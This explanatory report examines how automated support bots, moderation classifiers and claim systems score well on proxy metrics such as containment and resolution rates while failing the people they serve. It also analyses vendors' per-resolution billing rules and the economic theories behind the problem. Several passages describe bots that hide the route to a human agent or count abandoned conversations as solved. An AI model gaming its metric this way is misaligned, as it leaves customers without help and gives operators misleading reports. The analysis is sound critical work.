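# When Automated Services Look Successful on Their Metrics but Serve People Worse

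## How automated services work and how they are scored

Companies and public agencies use automated systems, a growing share of them built on AI, to answer customers, enforce the rules of social media platforms and decide insurance claims. They judge these systems mostly by proxy metrics, which are easy to collect and stand in for the result the service exists to produce. Examples include the number of calls that never reached an employee, posts removed or claims processed. An outcome measure records whether the person got the right result, such as whether the insurer paid a valid claim. Managers rely on proxy metrics because they often rise and fall with outcome measures, but a proxy metric can improve when the outcome does not.

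An Instagram user reported an AI-manipulated image of a nude woman resembling an Indian public figure. Nobody at Meta, which owns Instagram, reviewed the report within 48 hours, and the company's system then closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The user then turned to the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and that decided the case in July 2024. According to ABC News' *Meta's Oversight Board says deepfake policies need update*, Meta concluded only after the user went to the Board that leaving the image up had been an error. Until then, a tally of closed cases would have risen by two while the image stayed on Instagram.

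### A support conversation

A support conversation begins when a customer opens a chat window or dials a number. The organisation counts the contact, which later enters the deflection rate, the share of expected or incoming contacts that never reach a human worker. On many lines an AI agent now answers, asks for identifying details and tries to work out what the customer needs. Its answers depend on the quality of the material that people still prepare for it. In KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, Marcela Escobar-Alava, a former chief information officer of the US Social Security Administration, recalled that her team had wanted to clean up the agency's policy data before launching a phone bot. The next administration launched one before the cleanup.

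The system then answers a question or runs a procedure, such as a password reset. *How to Measure AI Agent Performance in the Contact Center* (Goerz, 2026), a guide from the software vendor Rasa, defines "automation rate" as the share of started procedures that customers complete. A completed procedure may not solve the customer's problem. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hallucinating Customer Service Hell* (2026), a customer of the US cable company Xfinity gave an example. His new Wi-Fi extender would not connect. A voice that he took for a chatbot tried a reset, then started another process and read out its progress from 30% to 80% without saying what the process was. The call dropped. When Xfinity called back, another voice promised a fix within an hour, but an hour later the extender still did not work. A technician who visited a few days later found a weak signal on the line and replaced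 the router. He also found that the extender was defective, which resetting the modem could not have fixed.

Sending the technician was an escalation, the transfer of a case from an automated system to a human worker. Organisations count transfers to calculate the containment rate, which is the share of conversations begun with an automated system that end without transfer to a person. If 750 of 1,000 conversations end that way, the rate is 75%. Goerz calls this figure "deflection" and uses "containment" only for conversations after which the customer does not come back through any channel. Goerz also warns that many contact centres use the two words interchangeably. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the formula is given with it.

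Goerz also describes a chat in which the customer gets generic information, asks for a person, finds no way to reach one and leaves. That chat raises the containment rate just as a solved problem would. Callers to the Social Security Administration's national number can choose automated services or ask for an employee, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *SSA's Telephone Metrics*. John McGing called the agency on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. KFF Health News reported that he got canned answers to other questions until the bot "glitched or whatever" and put him through to a person. His transfer would lower the containment rate, even though only the transfer gave him a chance of an answer.

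Customers who reach a person may still not get the help they need. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026) is a set of stories that the British complaints service asked consumers to send in. In one, a customer of the courier DPD managed to get a chatbot to transfer him to a person but still did not get adequate help.

A conversation closes when the customer leaves, the system hangs up or an employee marks the ticket as done. The resolution rate is the share of cases in which the problem was solved, and it depends heavily on who or what decides that it was. Goerz asks customers and divides the number of confirmed solutions by the number of conversations in which the customer answered, so customers who ignore the question are not counted. Other organisations leave the decision to staff or to the software. After the Social Security Administration introduced its phone bot, senators asked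 how the bot determined that it had answered a caller's questions before hanging up (Senator Warren's office, 2025). The agency said in July 2025 that the bot handled nearly 41% of calls, but the meaning of that figure depends on how the bot decides that a call has been handled.

The repeat-contact rate, a check that needs no survey, is the share of cases in which the same person returns with the same problem within a set period, typically 24 to 48 hours according to Goerz. Recognising the same person across phone, chat and email is difficult. On many of Goerz's own projects, the user identifiers in one channel did not match those in another.

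### A post on a social platform

Content moderation starts at upload, before anyone has asked for help. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise rule-breaking material, scan the post and leave it up, take it down or send it to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* described this arrangement in 2024, when machines already made most moderation decisions. Meta has since begun moving the work to large language models. It also keeps banks of images that software can match with new uploads. Meta added the image of the Indian public figure to its bank only after the Board asked about it.

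When a classifier removes a post, the platform counts it among the posts it acted on. The proactive rate is the share of those posts that the platform found before any user reported them. It doesn't measure whether the removals were right. In one of the Board's earliest cases, a classifier trained to detect nudity removed an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical education and the top of the image said "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. A wrongful removal like this one raises the proactive rate if no user has reported the post.

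Wrongly removing a post lowers enforcement precision, the share of removed posts that the platform removed correctly. People have to recheck a sample of removals to estimate precision. After the Oversight Board criticized Meta, the company improved its detection of context. In 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human review 2,500 additional posts that the older system would have removed.

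Posts that stay up may reach a human reviewer through a queue that software ranks. User reports feed the queue, but even a large number of reports doesn't guarantee that a person will review the post. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* describes a post that 209 users reported in November 2025. One of those reports went to review, and an automated decision resolved it. The Board's June 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns a video of a woman that Meta's system flagged the day after its upload. Two users then reported the video and one of them appealed, but the post never ranked high enough for a person to look at it.

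Human review might not have changed the result, however. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists concluded that the video broke no rule and only restricted it to adults. The Board disagreed and ordered its removal. *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, published by the Oversight Board in May 2026, describes a similar case involving a fake video of a Scottish councillor. Two users reported the video and both appealed, but no reviewer saw it, and Meta's specialists later found no violation. The Board overturned that finding too, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Both cases are partly disputes about what the rules should forbid, which faster review would not resolve. Because the Board selects cases for their importance, these two show how a post can be handled but don't indicate how often this happens.

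Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that are of rule-breaking content, comes closest to measuring what users are exposed to. The platform draws a sample of views, and reviewers label what was on the screen. If they find five views of rule-breaking posts among 10,000, prevalence is 0.05%. Because the sample includes posts that nobody reported, prevalence includes missed violations that the proactive rate leaves out. However, reviewers still apply the platform's own reading of its rules, so a reviewer who agreed with Meta's specialists about the councillor's video would label it as harmless.

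### A claim for payment

An insurer should pay for what the policy covers and refuse what it does not, though it is not always easy to establish what is covered. In US health insurance, the process often begins before treatment with prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether it will pay. The doctor's office submits a request, and software compares it with the insurer's criteria. The software may approve a routine case at once, while nurses and doctors working for the insurer examine cases that need clinical judgment. The insurer records the number of requests, the time each decision took and the share it approved.

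After treatment, the hospital or doctor submits the claim. Software checks that the policy was in force, that the billing codes are valid and fit together, that the claim is not a duplicate and that any required authorization exists. It can pay a clean claim without anyone reading it. It rejects some of the others and passes the rest to claims staff, who ask for records or make the decision. The usual metrics are claims processed, days to payment and the share of claims that needed no human work, all of which measure speed and cost. Where customers file their own claims through an AI agent, the score can cover only the filing. In one of Goerz's examples, 480 of the 600 customers who start to file a claim finish, so the automation rate is 80%. Those 480 customers are counted before the insurer has decided their claims.

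If the insurer refuses to pay, it sends a notice with a reason, and the patient or doctor can appeal. The insurer's staff reconsider the case, and many US patients can then take it to an independent reviewer. The denial rate varies widely among US insurers and does not distinguish correct denials from wrong ones. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed denials that are reversed, provides some evidence of whether denials were correct. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 20, and the insurer reverses 10. The overturn rate is 50%, but no one has reconsidered the 980 denials that patients did not appeal.

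Public agencies make similar decisions about benefits. In 2025 the Social Security Administration began using automated analysis to look for anomalies in direct deposit changes, and anyone it flagged had to verify their identity in person. A financial adviser in Houston told KFF Health News that a client's payments stopped after her bank changed its routing number, because the agency had flagged her account for fraud. The client borrowed money from her family and travelled 30 minutes to an office to prove her identity. An outcome measure would record that the agency had stopped a valid payment, but a count of fraud checks would only record a completed check.

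### Three situations that are easy to confuse

None of these stories shows that automation made a service worse. Services run by people fail customers too. The Social Security Administration's website used to show that most callers waited two hours for an answer, according to Kathleen Romig, a former agency official who is critical of the new bot. Showing that automation did harm requires comparing the automated service with what people got before, or would have got without it. That comparison can have three outcomes.

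A service can get worse while its metric improves. If a company makes its human agents harder to reach and more customers give up, the containment rate rises, and a manager who looks only at that rate would have reason to think the service is doing well.

In other cases, the service gets worse and the metric shows it. In a sample report that Goerz offers to support teams, 78% of conversations end without a transfer, which looks healthy, but the share of customers who confirm a solution has fallen from 70% to 63% in a month. If the organisation ignores this decline, better measurement will not help much, because it already has the numbers but lacks a reason to act on them.

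The service also may not have gotten worse. Vagaro, a booking platform for salons and spas, reports that AI features let it resolve 44% of incoming requests automatically and cut resolution time by 87%, while customer satisfaction held at about 92%, according to CMSWire. These are the company's own figures, and satisfaction scores cover only the customers who respond, but the figures do not indicate a decline.

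A service can improve even when its metric is misleading. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reported that the Social Security Administration's "average speed of answer", the mean wait the agency records before a caller gets an answer, masked longer waits. The underlying inspector general's report also showed that phone service got better during fiscal 2025, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the flawed metric that service was declining.

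To tell the three situations apart, an investigator needs both the organisation's proxy metric and a measure of outcomes in comparable cases with and without automation. Such evidence is scarce, though there is more of it for customer service than for claims. The following sections examine which situation the available evidence supports in each service.

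## Theories of why a measured gain can hide a loss

Economists, psychologists and management researchers had studied the gap between metrics and results for decades before companies had chatbots. Some of their theories explain how a metric stops tracking results once people work to improve the metric. Others explain why an organisation would knowingly accept a loss of quality.

### What pressure does to a number

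In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, began to fight inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the remark to his paper on British monetary management. In his 2018 encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart recalled that he had intended it as a humorous, throwaway line, based on only limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good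 measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* dealt with audits of British universities.

Goodhart gave two reasons for the collapse. People whose performance counts towards a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities that set the target also want to report success, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation when they notice it. The second reason is important for automated services because the organisation that sets a containment target often decides what counts as containment. A manager who has promised the board a 70% containment rate has little reason to ask how many of the customers counted as contained gave up.

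The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from evaluations of social programmes. According to Campbell's law, using a number for important decisions corrupts the number and distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. His examples included police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could make the statistic misleading by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, so the pressure to raise the rate also undermined justice.

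Another of Campbell's examples is closer to customer service. When managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick interviews that did little good. When managers counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. Similarly, if an insurer scores its claims department on the share of claims paid without human work, simple claims might go through faster while complicated ones wait. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also pointed to numbers that had stayed fairly trustworthy, such as the US census, which few people had much reason to manipulate.

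Neither law specifies when a proxy metric will remain useful under pressure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) gave a mathematical answer in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They examine what happens to a goal G as someone selects for increasingly high values of a metric M. The answer depends on the discrepancy between G and M, particularly how often it is very large. If very large discrepancies are common enough, selecting for M can become useless for the goal (the "weak" form of Goodhart's law) or harmful to it (the "strong" form).

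Suppose a company tests many versions of a support bot and keeps the one with the highest containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human agent. If the versions differ mainly in how many problems they solve, the winner is probably a good bot. But if one version hides the route to an agent, almost none of its users will reach one, and it will win even though it solves few problems. The metric can therefore be badly misleading about the top scorer even when it is adequate for comparing ordinary versions.

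*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a harmless case, in which the correlation between M and G disappears among the top scorers while the average value of G approaches its maximum. Password resets could be an example. If nearly every version of the procedure succeeds, small differences in the completion rate no longer show which version is better, but customers still get their new passwords.

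### Where the effort goes

Standard theory implied that employers should reward measurable output, but Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) observed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many paid fixed wages even where good measures existed. Their explanation was that most jobs combine several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. They cited the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the tested skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

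In a two-task version of the model, the employer can measure task 1, though imperfectly, and cannot measure task 2 at all. The worker has limited attention, so more effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The employer chooses α₁, the reward per unit of measured performance. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best reward is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. In the fraction, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of effort on task 2 rises as the worker does more of it. The fraction is therefore how much effort the worker takes away from task 2 for each unit added to task 1. If the worker dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best reward is even weaker.

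Suppose an extra hour spent closing tickets is worth $50 to a company, and an extra hour of careful diagnosis is worth $80. If each added hour of closing tickets takes half an hour away from diagnosis, the best reward for closing them is 50 − 40, or $10 an hour, far less than the $50 the work seems to be worth. If it takes away 45 minutes, the best reward is 50 − 60, or −$10 an hour, so the company would do better to discourage closing tickets, even though that is the work it can measure.

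When only part of a job can be measured, it is sometimes best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time, and a fixed price works better. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave as the theory suggests. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would use employed salespeople, who typically have weaker incentives than independent ones. This evidence concerns how firms organise work and does not show how much customers lose when firms get the incentives wrong.

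For automated services, the theory has to be applied to the people who build, buy and tune the software, since they divide their attention between tasks and the software does not. If a product team's bonus depends on containment, its engineers will work on containment first and put off checking whether the answers were right. A vendor paid for every conversation marked as resolved has the same incentive.

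There is less to worry about when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. In that case, C₁₂ in the formula is negative and the best reward goes up. The cleanup of policy data that Marcela Escobar-Alava's team wanted at the Social Security Administration is probably an example, since better source material should let a bot answer more questions and answer them correctly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks where possible, so that one worker has strong incentives on the tasks that are easy to measure and another has weak incentives on the rest. A company follows this advice if it gives password resets to a bot and disputed bills to experienced staff, as long as it doesn't score the staff on how quickly they finish.

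The worker in this model knows that the metric differs from the goal and responds to the pay, but managers can lose sight of the difference. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler called this "surrogation". For example, a manager who has to improve customer satisfaction comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In an experiment, the researchers paid some participants for results on one measure of a strategy and others for results on several. Participants with one measure were more inclined to treat it as the strategy itself. A laboratory experiment can't establish how strong the effect is in an experienced head of customer service, but it suggests that a company with one headline number is at greater risk than one that also tracks repeat contacts and confirmed solutions. It also suggests that a manager could report a misleading containment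 rate in good faith.

### Cutting costs at someone else's expense

A company may also understand its metrics well and still cut too far, because it keeps the savings while someone else bears the damage. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) analyzed this problem for governments that hire private firms to run services such as prisons. They assume that no contract can specify everything that matters about quality. A prison operator can therefore hire fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract, and because it controls the prison, it does not need the government's permission.

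Let e be the effort that the operator puts into cutting costs, with each unit of effort costing 1. The effort saves c(e) and lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(e). Savings have diminishing returns, so c′(e), the saving from one more unit of effort, falls as e rises. Society as a whole gains c(e) − b(e) − e. This is largest where one more unit of effort adds nothing, that is, where

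c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

The owner keeps the savings and does not bear the loss of quality, so the owner's gain is c(e) − e, which is largest where

c′(e) = 1

At the level of effort that is best for society, c′(e) equals 1 + b′(e), which is more than 1. One more unit of effort would still save the owner more than it costs, so the owner keeps cutting costs past that level, until c′(e) falls to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c(e) = 4√e and b(e) = e. Society would choose e = 1, which saves 4, lowers quality by 1 and costs 1 in effort, for a total gain of 2. The owner chooses e = 4, which saves 8, lowers quality by 4 and costs 4 in effort, for a total gain of zero. The owner's choice would look better in a report that showed only savings, because the savings are twice as large.

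Even the amount of cost cutting that is best for society lowers quality, so a small fall in satisfaction after a company automates its support line doesn't prove that the company made a mistake. The savings may be worth more than what customers lost. Similarly, Hart and colleagues point out that politically motivated overstaffing at state airlines may have pushed quality higher than was worth paying for. But their model leaves out cuts that do more damage than they save, which they acknowledge can happen, so real losses could be worse than the model allows.

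The model can favor either public or private operation. Hart and colleagues also include effort to improve quality. A private operator must negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement and receives only half of the gain, so it makes too few improvements. A public employee needs approval for both improvements and cost cuts, gets only part of the benefit from either, and does too little of both. Private operation is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality may be higher or lower. Private operation is clearly better where cutting costs hardly hurts quality. Public operation is clearly better where the harm to quality nearly cancels the savings and public employees are not at much of a disadvantage in improving quality, or where improvements matter little.

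For automated services, this suggests looking at b(e) first. Automating order-status enquiries probably does little damage even if the company considers only its costs, but automating an insurer's decisions on whether to pay for operations could do much more. The model doesn't fit exactly, because it assumes that the government buys the service and suffers the loss of quality, whereas customers suffer the loss on a company's own support line. The algebra still holds as long as the company keeps the savings, customers bear the loss and their contracts are too vague to prevent it. A home internet contract, for example, is unlikely to limit how long a customer can be kept dealing with a bot.

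### When the owner pays for poor quality

Hart and colleagues show that competition can change the result. If customers buy the service directly, can judge its quality and can choose among many suppliers, a supplier that lowers quality has to lower its price by the same amount. The owner's gain then equals society's, c(e) − b(e) − e, and the excessive cutting stops. Hart and colleagues thought the assumption that customers can judge quality was good for most goods, plausible for education and probably wrong for health care.

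Most companies are somewhere in between. If the owner bears a share s of the quality loss, the owner's condition becomes c′(e) − s × b′(e) = 1. With the invented numbers used above, the results are:

| Share of the quality loss borne by the owner | Cost-cutting effort | Savings | Quality loss | Total gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Half | 1.78 | 5.33 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
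| All | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In this example, an owner who bears half of the loss already achieves most of the possible gain. Other numbers would give other results, but imperfect pressure on a company can still be useful.

Reputation raises the share if unhappy customers warn others or remember the experience when their contract comes up for renewal. A company that worries about its reputation may reverse part of a cut, as the payments company Klarna did in 2025 when it began hiring human support staff again. Liability raises the share if customers can show a loss large enough to be worth pursuing. A patient with an unpaid hospital bill might sue, but hardly anyone will sue over an hour wasted on a chatbot. People who depend on a public agency can't take their business elsewhere, so the pressure has to come from legislators, auditors and the press.

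Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a reason to doubt that competition always helps. When quality declines, customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He was puzzled that the Nigerian railways performed badly despite vigorous competition from trucks. He argued that the state covered the railways' losses, so departing customers put little pressure on managers, while the customers who would have complained the loudest had already switched to trucks.

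Users of an automated service can leave the company, which costs it revenue, or leave only the conversation. A customer who closes the chat window in frustration but keeps paying the monthly bill costs the company nothing for now and raises its containment rate. People who leave don't complain either. If complaints fall after a company introduces a bot, the bot may be solving more problems, or customers may have stopped expecting an answer. To find out which, the company would have to contact the people who left.

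### Customers who come back

Customers who neither leave nor give up will try again. John Seddon, a British management consultant, distinguished "value demand", the contacts a service exists to handle, from "failure demand", the contacts that arise only because the service earlier failed to do something or to do it right. For an internet provider, a request to install a new connection is value demand, while a call to ask why the technician never came is failure demand.

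Organisations that look only at the number of contacts can easily confuse the two. A bot that tells callers when a late payment will arrive may handle thousands of calls, which lowers the cost per call and raises the deflection rate, but the payments are still late. Seddon advised finding out why people have to call and removing the cause, which would make most of those calls unnecessary. His theory also implies that a company can reduce its cost per contact while its total costs rise, if poor answers lead to enough additional calls.

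Failure demand is hard to measure because someone has to read or listen to a sample of contacts and judge why each person got in touch. A second call from the same customer may concern a new problem. A bot that handles failure demand well still has some value. It does not make a late payment arrive sooner, but it can tell the person waiting when to expect the money, without an hour on hold. However, by making these contacts cheaper to handle, the bot may lead the organisation to tolerate the failure that causes them.

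### When passing a customer on is efficient

A good service may fail at its first attempt to solve a problem and may transfer some customers, as Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) show in *Customer Service Operations*, though the theories so far might suggest otherwise. They model the first line of support as a gatekeeper that tries a list of solutions in a fixed order, each with its own duration and chance of success. After a failed attempt, a human agent can try the next solution or transfer the customer to an expert. In a "warm" transfer, the agent stays on to explain the problem, which takes more of the agent's time but saves the expert's. In a "cold" transfer, the agent just places the customer in the expert's queue. When Dada and colleagues surveyed customers, they preferred warm transfers even if these meant a longer wait.

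Whether to keep trying to help a customer depends on how many others are waiting. In one numerical example, the first attempt takes two periods and works half the time, while the second takes six periods and always works. The company earns nothing from a customer it transfers. But once the chance that a new customer arrives in any period passes about 40%, a company that transfers every customer after a failed first attempt earns more than one that never transfers, because each transfer frees the agent to spend six periods on other people. With room for six customers in the queue, a simple rule of starting to transfer when three are waiting did nearly as well as the best possible policy.

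A chatbot's choice is different because it can talk to a virtually unlimited number of customers at once. Stopping early has no benefit, so in the model the chatbot tries every solution it has and then makes a cold transfer, because Dada and colleagues assume that chatbots cannot make warm ones. A bot that passed on a good summary of the conversation would ease that restriction.

In one scenario, with medium wages and bot training costs that start low but rise quickly, the most profitable service without a chatbot has three human agents who pass on every customer they cannot help at the first attempt, and it earns 1.70 per period. Adding a bot and changing nothing else raises profit to 2.40. If the three agents then stop transferring customers and see every case through, better service attracts more demand and profit reaches 2.70. The most profitable design, at 2.82, has two agents who never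 transfer anyone. The company has fewer staff, but customers who reach an agent get better service.

The bot in that design solves only about 30% of the requests it receives and transfers the rest, so its containment rate would look poor next to the figures many vendors advertise. Raising its success rate would cost more than it was worth. Across the 12 scenarios that Dada and colleagues tested, the best success rate for the company ranged from 90%, where training was cheap, to zero, where training was expensive and wages were low enough that the company did better without a bot. A containment target borrowed from another company is therefore little use, and a manager who tries to reach it by making transfers harder would block the transfers the design depends on.

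These calculations are for an imaginary company and rest on generous assumptions. Every customer who gets into the system eventually receives a solution, so nobody gives up halfway or leaves with a wrong answer that the company counts as a success. Customers also know how well each channel performs before they choose one, and the company delivers the performance it announces. Poor service therefore reduces demand straight away. If customers find out how good a bot is only after they need its help, the company is more like the prison operator, who keeps the savings and leaves the loss to others.

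## How counting rules turn unsolved problems into successes

Some companies that sell support bots charge only when the bot resolves a problem. Futurum Group's *Salesforce's Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that 18.7% of enterprises use this kind of outcome-based pricing, based on a survey of 830 software decision makers in the first half of 2026. A seller that charges this way must define a resolution in writing. Its invoices follow that definition, so the definition is better evidence of what a resolution rate means than the seller's advertising.

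### What the sellers count

Intercom, a software company now called Fin after its bot, charges $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the company's guide to its charges, describes two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the bot's last answer without asking for more help. If a customer finds the answer frustrating and just leaves, Intercom counts this as an assumed resolution and charges for it. It doesn't charge if the bot notices the frustration and transfers the customer to a person.

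Some of the rules favour the buyer. Intercom charges nothing if the bot only returned a greeting, or if it asked a clarifying question that the customer never answered. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill, even in a later billing period.

Other rules favour the seller. A company can set Fin to collect information before it transfers a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person, gets these questions and stops replying, Intercom still records a resolution and charges for it. Under Fin's terms for companies that run the bot on another firm's help desk, a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer has asked for a person. Intercom's own staff have misdescribed the rules. They told users at an event that Intercom would cancel the charge if a human colleague replied after the bot answered, then corrected this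 in a forum thread started by bosbeest, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, introduced a similar charge of $2 per resolution for its Agentforce Help Agent in July 2026. Prasad Raje, a senior vice president there, gave Martin the formal definition of a resolution in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns of messages, end without explicitly negative feedback, and end without escalation unless the final feedback is explicitly positive. A conversation can meet this definition after the customer has been silent for two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone.

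Martin asked whether someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a success. Raje answered that only what happens inside the conversation matters, and that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". When Salesforce launched the product, it promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition, that promise applies only if unhappy customers say so or ask for a person.

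Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training course on its analytics dashboard, classes a session that times out as abandoned, and the default timeout is also two hours. The same session could therefore count as abandoned on the dashboard and as resolved on the invoice. For its own help site, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a human, and it separately tracks the resolutions that customers confirm. If Salesforce used that definition when it advertised that its bot had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries there, the 70% is a containment rate.

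Zendesk, another seller of help-desk software, waits 72 hours and then has a large language model review the conversation. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, conversations that pass become "verified resolutions" and count against an allowance the buyer has paid for, while those that fail become "contained resolutions" and don't. According to *About customer service agent resolutions*, Atlassian also has a language model decide, and it excludes any conversation that led to a handoff or a new work item for staff. SparrowDesk, a smaller seller, counts a conversation as resolved after 24 hours without a further message.

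| Seller | Wait after the last message | Who decides when the customer is silent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin, on other firms' help desks | 24 hours | Timer | $0.99 per resolution, beyond those in the base plan |
| Salesforce Help Agent | 2 hours in chat, 10 minutes by phone | Timer | $2 per resolution |
| SparrowDesk | 24 hours | Timer | Per resolution |
| Zendesk | 72 hours | AI model | From a paid allowance |
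| Atlassian | None given | AI model | Free for now, per resolution later |

These differences make advertised rates hard to compare. Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of Intercom in September, advertises an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin without saying how much of it customers confirmed. But buyers can see the split for their own customers, because the reports Sher describes in *Fin AI Agent reporting* show confirmed and assumed resolutions separately. My AskAI, a competitor, reports in *Containment vs deflection vs resolution* (2026) that the travel software company TravelJoy went from a 24% resolution rate with Zendesk's bot to 80% with My AskAI's. My AskAI acknowledges that each figure uses the vendor's own definition, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from better answers.

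### The customer, the timer and the AI judge

Asking the customer is the most direct way to find out whether a problem is solved, but many customers don't reply. According to *Closing the Service* (2026), a working paper on when to end support chats, often more than 20% of customers leave without any closing signal. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, point out that this makes it unclear whether the company served the customer or the customer gave up. A timer that closes inactive chats puts both groups in the same category.

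Companies also use timers to manage workload. An employee who handles several chats at once needs to know when one is over, so companies commonly close a chat after a period of inactivity. Castellanos, Daw and colleagues (2024) explain that a long wait ties up capacity, while a short one risks angering customers by closing their conversations too early. The best timer for managing workload may be far too short to show whether an answer worked.

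An AI judge can do better than a timer in some cases. If a customer asks about a refund and leaves after the bot explains how to change a password, a language model can recognise from the text that the answer was useless. Salesforce concedes in *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* that a customer's "thank you" might count as a deflection whether or not the bot resolved the issue. Its dashboard metrics now use a language model to evaluate the whole session instead. Buyers can edit the model's instructions to fit their own definition of success, including a more lenient one.

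A grader's instructions can reintroduce the rule that silence counts as success. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric for language models that grade calls handled by human agents. On the customer experience question, the grader should answer yes if the experience was positive or neutral, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end, so a call in which the customer quietly gave up could pass.

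A judge that reads only the conversation also misses what happened outside it. In an example from Goerz's guide, a customer resets a password, but the new one doesn't work because of a system fault, so the customer resets it again with the same result. The bot has completed two procedures out of two, but the customer still can't log in. A bot may also tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment never went through. The transcript would look like a success, and the company would have to check its billing records to find the failure.

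Zendesk's judge also determines which conversations Zendesk may charge for. Zendesk shows buyers the category it assigned to each conversation and why, so they can look for mistakes. Info-Tech Research Group's *Zendesk bets on AI that solves, not just deflects* argues that the claim of verified resolution can't be checked without something like Quality Score, a planned Zendesk tool that analyses every interaction. But Zendesk would also supply that tool, so a buyer who wants an independent estimate of the judge's errors would still need people to check a sample of conversations.

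### Ten thousand contacts

To illustrate the effect of these rules, suppose a company receives 10,000 contacts a month. Staff handle all of them at $8 each and solve 85%, so the company spends $80,000 and solves 8,500 cases.

The company then adds a bot that takes every contact first, at $1 each. The bot ends 7,000 conversations, a containment rate of 70%, and transfers the other 3,000 to staff. Of those 7,000 customers, 4,200 get their problem solved, 1,500 come back and reach staff, and 1,300 give up.

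The company's dashboard counts every conversation the bot ended as finished. It shows a total cost of $34,000, with $10,000 for the bot and $24,000 for the 3,000 transfers. The 1,500 people who come back cost another $12,000 in staff time, which brings the true cost to $46,000. The company has still saved a lot of money, but the dashboard overstates the saving by more than a third.

The bot solves 4,200 cases, and staff solve 3,825 (85%) of the 4,500 that reach them. The total is 8,025, which is 475 fewer than before. Yet cost per solved case, which a manager who distrusts containment might use instead, falls from $9.41 to $5.73, because total cost has dropped by 42.5% and the number of solved cases by only 5.6%.

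Cost per solved case can even fall because customers give up. Each case that staff solve costs $9.41, well above the new average, so the average falls when someone gives up before reaching staff. If the company dismissed all its staff and the bot still solved 4,200 cases, each would cost $2.38, but 5,800 people would have unsolved problems. The company needs to report the number of solved cases alongside the cost per solved case.

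The change might still be worth making. The company saves $34,000 but solves 475 fewer cases, so it saves about $72 for each case it no longer solves. That could be a good trade if those cases are questions about delivery times, but a bad one if they are wrongly blocked bank accounts. The example assumes that nobody gave up in the queue before the company introduced the bot. If more than about 560 of the 10,000 had hung up before reaching staff, the old service would have solved fewer cases than the new one.

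### Moving the headline number

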